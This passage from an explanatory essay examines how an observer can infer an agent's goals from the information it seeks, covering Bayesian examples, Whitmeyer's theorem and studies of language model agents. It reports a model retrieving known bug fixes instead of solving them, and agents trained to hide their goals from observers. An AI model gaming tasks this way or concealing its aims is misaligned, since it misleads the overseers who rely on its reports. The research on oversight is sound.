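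With more reasoning, by contrast, gpt-oss-120b used the solution more often. On Terminal-Bench, the rate rose from 11 percent of runs at the lowest reasoning setting to 37 percent at the highest. On SWE-Bench it rose from 0.8 to 17.4 percent, but on AppWorld it stayed near zero. Telling the model to explore and to investigate every file it found also raised the rate on Terminal-Bench, from 23 to 37 percent. The researchers tried three ways of fine-tuning agents to make better use of what they came across, but none worked.

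To check whether the agents thought the solution was a trap, the researchers had a language model read the agents' written reasoning in runs where they saw the solution but didn't use it. It found no case in which an agent said it suspected a trap. In over 96 percent of these runs on SWE-Bench, the agents never mentioned the solution in their reasoning. Written reasoning can leave things out, so this doesn't completely rule out suspicion. Inability doesn't explain why the agents didn't use the solution, because when the researchers told gpt-oss-120b to find the file and run it, the model did so in 95 percent of runs and solved 82 percent of the tasks.

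These agents went on working at the task without using the solution they had seen. An observer who assumes that any agent that wants to finish its task will use a solution it has seen would have to conclude, despite that work, that these agents didn't want to finish.

Newer models often look for existing answers. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, written for the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain had an agent audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of old software bugs. In 63 percent of its successes, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working one out. When Jain blocked access to the fixes, Opus 4.8's score fell by 14 points and the older Opus 4.6's by less than one. OpenAI's models generally lost less than Opus 4.8. This was a test of searching for an answer, so it doesn't show that Opus 4.8 would notice one it wasn't looking for.

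*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found that three recent open models tried to obtain existing solutions in 55 to 91 percent of runs. An added instruction to solve the problem independently cut this to between 1 and 14 percent, so the models had searched partly because nobody had told them not to. On one of the two benchmarks, following the instruction lowered their success rate by up to 12.7 percentage points. An agent that wanted only a passing score would have no reason to accept that loss unless it expected a penalty for disobeying. The searching alone was therefore weak evidence that the models wanted only a passing score.

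### What the observer has to assume

The calculation with ten goals used 0.95 as the probability that a robot with an errand explores. This assumes the robot is rational, meaning that it usually sees what helps its goal and does it. If the robot instead always tried to do whatever served its goal worst, it would explore with probability 0.05 if it had an errand and 0.8 if it wanted to stay on its charger. Seeing it explore would then raise the probability that it wants to stay on its charger from 10 to 64 percent, whereas under the original assumption that probability fell to 2 percent.

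*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* shows that behavior alone can't determine what an agent wants. The paper describes an agent as a reward function, which specifies what the agent wants, combined with a planner, which turns any reward function into behavior. For every reward function and every way of behaving, some planner connects the two, because a planner can produce the same behavior whatever the reward function is. A robot that reads door labels might want information and plan well, hate information and plan as badly as possible, or want nothing and read labels by reflex. Nobody expects to meet the second kind of robot, but it could behave exactly like the first.

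The paper argues that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the strange ones, however contrived they seem. It measures simplicity by the length of the computer program needed to state an explanation. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible account of an agent makes the program only slightly longer and leaves the behavior unchanged. The explanation in which the agent wants nothing is among the shortest of all, because it only has to describe the behavior, while a realistic account of a person also has to separate what the person wants from their many biases.

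More observation can't decide between these explanations either. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes how an observer could narrow down a perfect planner's rewards by watching it in different environments. This doesn't work when the planner is also unknown. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that the relative probability of two theories never changes if they make the same predictions.

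Whether we say the robot loves information or hates it makes no difference to someone who only wants to predict which door it will open next. It matters to an engineer who wants to improve the robot's planning, because better planning would make a robot that loves information read more labels and one that hates it stop reading them.

Less extreme assumptions can also lead an observer to mistake a means for an end. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, works late into the night and misses the deadline. Most people would say that the student underestimated the work. But an observer who assumes that the student simply overvalues short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night. An assistant that believed this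 might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn an agent's biases from data instead of assuming them. They simulated agents with various biases, such as shortsightedness and overconfidence, in small grid worlds, and had the program infer both how the agents planned and what rewards they were pursuing. When the program started from the assumption that the agents were close to optimal, someone acting on the rewards it inferred would get 86 percent of the best possible total on average. Without that assumption, they would get about 3 percent. Although the program without the assumption inferred rewards poorly, it was better at predicting behavior. In new grid worlds, it predicted an optimal agent's moves correctly 72 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the program that made the assumption.

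In their other method, the observer first watched the agents on tasks whose rewards it already knew. This did slightly better, reaching 90 percent. Someone interpreting an agent's exploring could similarly give the agent known goals, record how often it explores under each, and use those frequencies instead of guesses like 0.95 and 0.2.

This works only if the agent plans in much the same way on the new task, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. That assumption would have been false for gpt-oss-120b, which used the planted solution in 37 percent of runs on Terminal-Bench but almost never on AppWorld. The observer would need to measure the agent on similar tasks, with the same tools, instructions and reasoning setting.

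## What the choice of information reveals about a goal

After seeing the robot explore, the observer in the ten-goal example still could not tell nine errands apart. Each had a probability of 0.109, and there was a 0.023 chance that the robot only wanted to stay on its charger. Suppose the robot now opens one employee's personnel record. It would do this with probability 0.7 if its errand were to find that employee, and with probability 0.03, perhaps by accident, if it had any of the other nine goals.

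Bayes' rule gives a weight of 0.109 × 0.7 = 0.076 to the errand of finding the employee, and 0.891 × 0.03 = 0.027 to the other goals together. Dividing 0.076 by the total gives a probability of about 0.74 that the errand is to find the employee.

| | After the robot explores | If it then opens the file | If it leaves the file closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the employee | 0.109 | 0.740 | 0.036 |
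| Each of the other eight errands | 0.109 | 0.032 | 0.117 |
| Staying on the charger | 0.023 | 0.007 | 0.025 |
| Uncertainty about the goal (bits) | 3.25 | 1.63 | 3.21 |

Seeing the robot explore removes 0.07 bits of uncertainty about its goal, since exploring is equally likely under all nine errands. Seeing it then open the file removes another 1.6 bits, because the robot is about 23 times as likely to open this file if its errand is to find the employee as it is under any other goal.

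An act that few goals call for is also rare. The observer expects the robot to open the file only about one time in ten, and learns almost nothing if it doesn't. On average, watching this one file reduces the observer's uncertainty about the goal by 0.21 bits. How much the observer learns also depends on how often robots open files they don't need. If robots with other goals opened the file with probability 0.1 instead of 0.03, seeing the robot open it would raise the probability that it is looking for the employee only to 0.46.

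People infer goals from everyday questions. *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (2023) gives the example of a customer who asks whether a café has iced tea. A waiter who has none will naturally guess that the customer wants a cold drink and mention the iced coffee. In a small study reported in *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (2025), 35 people read a short scenario and a question, then named three goals the questioner might have. Of their answers, 42 percent were specific goals, 35 percent were getting the thing mentioned, and 17 percent were general information seeking.

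### What one choice between two sensors shows

Numbers like 0.7 and 0.03 are guesses about how a robot with a given goal would behave, but in a simple enough decision problem, an observer can calculate which information each goal favors. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and is worth 3 if it is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. If the agent believes with probability p that the prize is on the left, opening the left door has an expected value of 3p and opening the right door has an expected value of 1 − p. These are equal when p is 0.25, so the agent opens the right door only when p is below 0.25.

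The observer doesn't know what the prizes are worth to the agent, but can offer it a choice between the 80 percent sensor and the detector that lights up the correct door half the time. The agent expects 1.60 with the sensor and 1.75 with the detector, so it takes the detector. An agent with a switching point between 0.4 and 0.6 would have taken the sensor. From this one choice, the observer can conclude that one prize is worth at least 1.5 times as much to the agent as the other, but not which prize is worth more.

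*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the general rule for two possible states. One signal is at least as good as another for every decision with a single switching point exactly when Blackwell's theorem ranks it at least as high. If the theorem doesn't rank the two signals, each is better for some switching points, so an agent's choice between them narrows down its own switching point. If the theorem does rank them, every agent can be expected to take the better one, so an observer can learn something only by finding out whether the agent minds having the worse one.

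### Whitmeyer's theorem

Whitmeyer proved that for any decision problem with finitely many states and finitely many actions worth taking, an observer can use a finite list of comparisons between signals to identify how many such actions there are and at which beliefs each is best. If the observer can also measure a few differences in how much the agent values signals, they can identify the payoffs, up to an amount that depends on the state but not on the action.

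The proof works by blurring a signal, which means merging two of its readings so that the agent can't tell them apart. The agent is indifferent to this exactly when some single action is best after both readings; otherwise, it would have acted differently on them.

Suppose a lamp can show three colors. The agent's belief in the left door becomes 0 if it sees red, 0.25 if it sees yellow and 1 if it sees green. The agent expects to see red 20 percent of the time, yellow 40 percent and green 40 percent.

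| What the observer blurs | Agent's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 |
| Red and yellow | 1.7 |
| Yellow and green | 1.7 |
| Red and green | 1.5 |

The agent doesn't care whether the observer distinguishes red from yellow, so one action must be best at every belief from 0 to 0.25. It also doesn't care whether the observer distinguishes yellow from green, so one action must be best at every belief from 0.25 to 1. But it does care whether the observer distinguishes red from green, so no single action can be best at every belief. The best action must therefore change at exactly 0.25.

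These three comparisons would come out the same if the prizes were worth 30 and 10, and no other rankings could reveal the difference. The observer can find the scale only by measuring how much the agent loses when red and green are blurred. A loss of 0.2 means opening the correct door instead of the wrong one is worth 3 when the prize is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. With prizes of 30 and 10, the loss would be 2. Whitmeyer's proof uses one such measurement for each pair of neighboring regions of belief.

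In this example, the observer happened to have a lamp with a reading at exactly 0.25. Whitmeyer shows that a suitable list of comparisons exists for every decision problem, but gives no procedure for finding it. If the observer knows that there is one switching point and that it is below 0.5, they can narrow it down by offering sensors of different accuracies. Our agent has no use for a sensor that is right 75 percent of the time or less. The observer can locate the switching point to within 0.001 in nine comparisons by halving the range each time. But in some of these comparisons the observer must notice very weak preferences, since even a 76 percent sensor is worth only 0.02 to the agent.

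An agent that values bits of information for their own sake would object to any loss of detail that merged two different beliefs. So would the forecaster in Frankel and Kamenica's work, because its best report is different for each belief. The theorem doesn't cover either agent, because it assumes that only finitely many actions are worth taking.

### What the choices leave hidden

Suppose the agent also gains 100 whenever the prize is on the left, whichever door it opens. This gain matters far more to the agent than the prize does, but it doesn't change which door the agent should open or how much any sensor is worth. The observer therefore can't detect the gain from the agent's choices of information, and would see the same choices if the agent lost 100 instead.

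An agent's choice of information reveals a goal only as far as the agent believes it can affect the outcome. For example, a cleaning robot might want a rival company's robots to break down. While it can do nothing about them, this goal gives it no practical reason to ask where they are, and it will ask the same questions as any other cleaner. It might start asking about them once somebody gives it a key to the room where they charge, or earlier if it expects to get one.

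The observer may also be unable to separate what the agent wants from what it believes. Unlike the agent above, another agent might value both prizes at 2 and think the prize is on the left with probability 0.75. For both agents, multiplying each prize's value by its probability gives 1.5 for the left door and 0.5 for the right, so any given sensor is worth the same to both. Whitmeyer proves that an observer doesn't need to know an agent's prior to work out how much any signal is worth to it. But without the prior, the observer can't tell whether an agent favors the left door because the prize there is more valuable or because the prize is more likely to be there.

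The information an agent seeks also depends on its options. In *Making Information More Valuable*, Whitmeyer (2026) describes a doctor treating an injured hand that may be sprained or broken. At first the insurer covers only a cast, so the doctor must apply one or do nothing. If the doctor is undecided between these, any evidence about the injury is useful. The insurer then adds a program of gentle exercises, which is the best choice when the doctor is unsure about the injury. Weak evidence is now worthless, because the doctor would prescribe the exercises anyway. An observer who didn't know about the new treatment might conclude that the doctor had stopped caring about the patient.

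### A trained system acting over many steps

Few of the theorem's assumptions hold for a trained system in a real building or on the web. For example, the theorem assumes that the observer knows all the possible states. Nobody could list everything that might matter to a language model searching a company's files, and a sensible choice can look strange if the observer has left out a state. An agent that pays for the 60 percent sensor, which seems useless, may be using it to check whether the power is on, a possibility the observer hadn't included.

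The theorem also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. Arghal and colleagues note that experiments on behavior can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer sees everything and can design the environments, and if the agent pursues its goal optimally even in new situations. They consider these conditions unlikely to hold for agents based on language models. Liu and colleagues point out that such an agent may give a polished answer without having seen the evidence it needed. An observer therefore can't assume that a question the agent didn't ask was irrelevant to its goal.

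Over many steps, the agent also uses the same information for several decisions. Suppose two separate decisions depend on where the prize is, with switching points at 0.25 and 0.6. The agent will rank sensors the same way as an agent with one decision and three possible actions. The observer can find both switching points but can't tell whether they belong to one decision or two.

This also limits what an observer can learn from an agent's interest in broadly useful information. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* proves that adding a separate decision never lowers the value of a signal. If a robot spends an hour getting a floor plan, that suggests it expects to do a lot in the building. It doesn't suggest what the robot will do there, since all nine errands may make it equally likely to want a floor plan.

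Whitmeyer's observer also needs the agent to choose between signals that differ only in what they reveal. If each reading costs our agent 0.05 and the observer doesn't know this, the agent will refuse every sensor that is right less than 77.5 percent of the time, and the observer will estimate the agent's switching point as 0.225 instead of 0.25. A single choice is also ambiguous, since the agent may prefer the signal it chose or may not care which one it gets. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) allows for both possibilities in its tests of choice data. An agent that didn't care and chose by tossing a coin would pick the same signal ten times in a row about once in 500 sets of ten, so the observer may have to repeat each comparison many times.

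### Recognizing what someone wants to know

Without calculating anything, people can often tell what someone is trying to find out. Croom and colleagues filmed 16 people shaking a closed box. In one round, the players had to work out whether it held 5 or 15 coins, and in the other, whether it held a ball or a cube. Another 100 people watched two silent videos of the same player and judged which video came from which round. They were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

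The coins might have moved the box differently from the single large object, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 small cubes in the box in both rounds. They told the players only that the box held 15, 20 or 25 objects in the number round, and spheres, cubes or cylinders in the shape round. Observers were still right 64 percent of the time, and did equally well in another experiment with only two sentences of explanation. They could even judge players who had guessed wrong about both number and shape. The players often shook the box up and down to judge number and tilted it from side to side to judge shape.

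In a later study with 216 videos, Croom and colleagues found that observers could also tell whether someone was shaking a box to learn something or to do something, such as mix up the contents.

An accuracy of 64 percent corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, much weaker than the 23 for the personnel file. The observers also recognized what the players wanted to know, but not why. The players wanted to know the number of coins because the experimenters had asked them, but a thief might shake the box the same way.

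A language model agent's queries can reveal more. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) gave agents research tasks that required both a company's private documents and the web. They gave a second model only the agent's web queries and had it guess which questions the agent was working on. The table shows how often the second model succeeded when the agent was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model.

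| Extra training for the agent | Tasks solved (%) | StepFun-3.5-Flash guessed the questions (%) | Claude Opus 4.7 guessed the questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 51 | 96 |
| Reward for the task | 59 | 64 | 99 |
| Reward for the task and for privacy | 58 | 24 | 76 |

Each guessing model judged whether its own guesses were close enough, so Opus 4.7 may have done better partly because it judged more leniently. The Opus figures also come from a smaller set of tasks.

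Several queries together can reveal much more about a goal than any one of them. If each of four queries is three times as likely under one project as under another, and the queries are independent given the project, together they multiply the odds in favor of the first project by 81. This may be one reason the goal of the agent trained only on the task was easier to infer, since that agent made 7.4 web queries per task, compared with 3.8 before training.

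An observer may not need the text of an agent's queries to infer its goal. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) inferred requests using only the names of the websites an agent visited and the timing of the visits. The agents visited 70 to 140 sites per request. A model given examples of requests and the resulting visits could recover over 73 percent of the functional and domain knowledge in a new request, by the researchers' measure. The method still worked when they hid 40 percent of the visits.

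The theorem's last assumption is that the agent isn't hiding anything. Gurung and colleagues show that an agent can learn to hide its interests with little loss in task performance. Their privacy-trained agent made more web queries than the untrained one, but only 17 percent of its queries named the company, compared with 43 percent of the untrained agent's. It might search for trends in health care technology, for example, instead of the company's own move to cloud computing. The designers rewarded concealment here, but an agent with its own reason to hide its goal could presumably use the same method.

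Jeong and colleagues tested defenses that added decoy requests or steered the agent toward general-purpose sources. The defenses made the attack 29 percent less effective on average. General-purpose sources help because agents with many different goals use them, so a visit to one reveals little about the agent's goal.

An agent may also ask a question for its effect on the listener. *The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning* (2024) proposes a test for this. The listener compares how likely the agent would be to ask the question if it wanted the answer with how likely it would be to ask if it wanted to convey something, averaging over what the agent might believe. A question whose answer the agent almost certainly knows is probably not a request for information. The test assumes that the listener has a good model of how the agent chooses questions, and an agent trying to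 mislead the listener could exploit this assumption.

### Price and stopping point

An agent's choice of information can reveal much more about its goal when the agent has to give something up to get it. Suppose the personnel file also contains a floor plan that would be useful for five of the other errands. If the file is within reach, a robot on one of those errands opens it with probability 0.5, so seeing the robot open it raises the probability that it is looking for the employee only to 0.21. But suppose the file is in the basement, ten minutes away, and the floor plan would save only two minutes. Robots on those five errands have no good reason to fetch it. If the probability that they do so falls back to 0.03, while a robot looking for the employee still fetches it with probability 0.7, seeing the robot fetch the file again raises the probability that it is looking for the employee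 to 0.74.

When an agent stops looking shows how much it has at stake. Suppose two doors are equally likely to hide a prize, and the prize is worth the same behind either. An agent can take as many independent readings from the 80 percent sensor as it likes, at one minute each. It does best to stop when one door is ahead by a certain number of readings, and that number depends on how many minutes the prize is worth to it.

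| When the agent stops | Confidence in its choice | What the prize is worth (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Before taking a reading | 50% | less than 3.3 |
| When one door is ahead by one | 80% | 3.3 to 14 |
| When one door is ahead by two | 94% | 14 to 44 |
| When one door is ahead by three | 98% | 44 to 154 |

An observer who sees the agent stop when one door is ahead by two can conclude that the agent values the prize at between 14 and 44 minutes of its time. This assumes that the agent knows how accurate the sensor is and what its own time is worth.

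Two papers develop more general versions of this inference. *Inverse Active Sensing* (Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2020) uses what an agent chooses to observe and when it decides to estimate how it weighs accuracy, speed and the cost of information. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020) tests whether an agent's decisions about when to stop are consistent with minimizing any cost. If they are, the method gives a set of possible costs rather than a single answer.

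An agent that learns by trying its options also reveals how much it values the ones it gives up. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied an observer who sees which options a learner tries but not the rewards it gets. The learner's early choices reveal how much worse the other options are than the best one, because it takes longer to rule out an option that is nearly as good. Once the learner has settled on the best option, its choices reveal only that the others are worse.

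One common method of learning tries all the remaining options in turn and drops an option when its average reward is clearly below the best average. If the learner has T rounds in total and drops an option after n tries, the observer can estimate the difference in average reward as

2√(2 ln T / n).

Over 100,000 rounds, an option that the learner drops after 1,000 tries is worse than the best option by about 0.30, on a reward scale of 0 to 1. If the learner drops it after 4,000 tries, the gap is about 0.15. Guo and colleagues prove that the error in such estimates shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the learner tried the option, and that no method can do much better. An observer therefore learns more from a learner that explores more, even though that learner earns less reward.

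The observer has to know the learner's method. Some learners try options at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commit to the one that looks best. They explore the same way whatever the rewards are, so their exploration reveals nothing about how much worse the rejected options are. An observer who knows the method but not exactly how cautious the learner is can still work out, for example, that one option falls short of the best by twice as much as another. Guo and colleagues note that people often choose partly at random, but they leave learners of this kind for later work. An observer of a trained network may not know its method at all.

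### What the agent does next

Two agents can need the same file for different purposes. A messenger and a thief might both look up where an employee sits, one to deliver a parcel and the other to steal a badge. An observer can't tell them apart by the file they chose, but probably can by what they do at the desk.

The robot's next action can also confirm the observer's guess. Suppose it goes straight from the file to the employee's desk, which it would do with probability 0.9 if it were looking for the employee and 0.05 otherwise. The probability that it is looking for the employee then rises from 0.74 to 0.98.

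An agent's choice of information is harder to interpret when the agent doesn't seem to use what it learned. In the original two-door case, where the agent started out 60 percent confident in the left door, the 80 percent sensor pointed left 56 percent of the time. In those cases, the agent opened the door it would have opened anyway, although the sensor was well worth consulting. A robot might likewise read the personnel file, find that the employee is on vacation and go back to its charger. Language model agents also sometimes ignore useful information, as the experiments with planted solutions showed.

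Even someone who sees everything an agent does may misjudge its goal. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) tested programs that guess an agent's goal from its path. The best one was right 14 percent of the time after seeing the first tenth of the path, 36 percent after half, 59 percent after nine tenths and 56 percent after the whole path.
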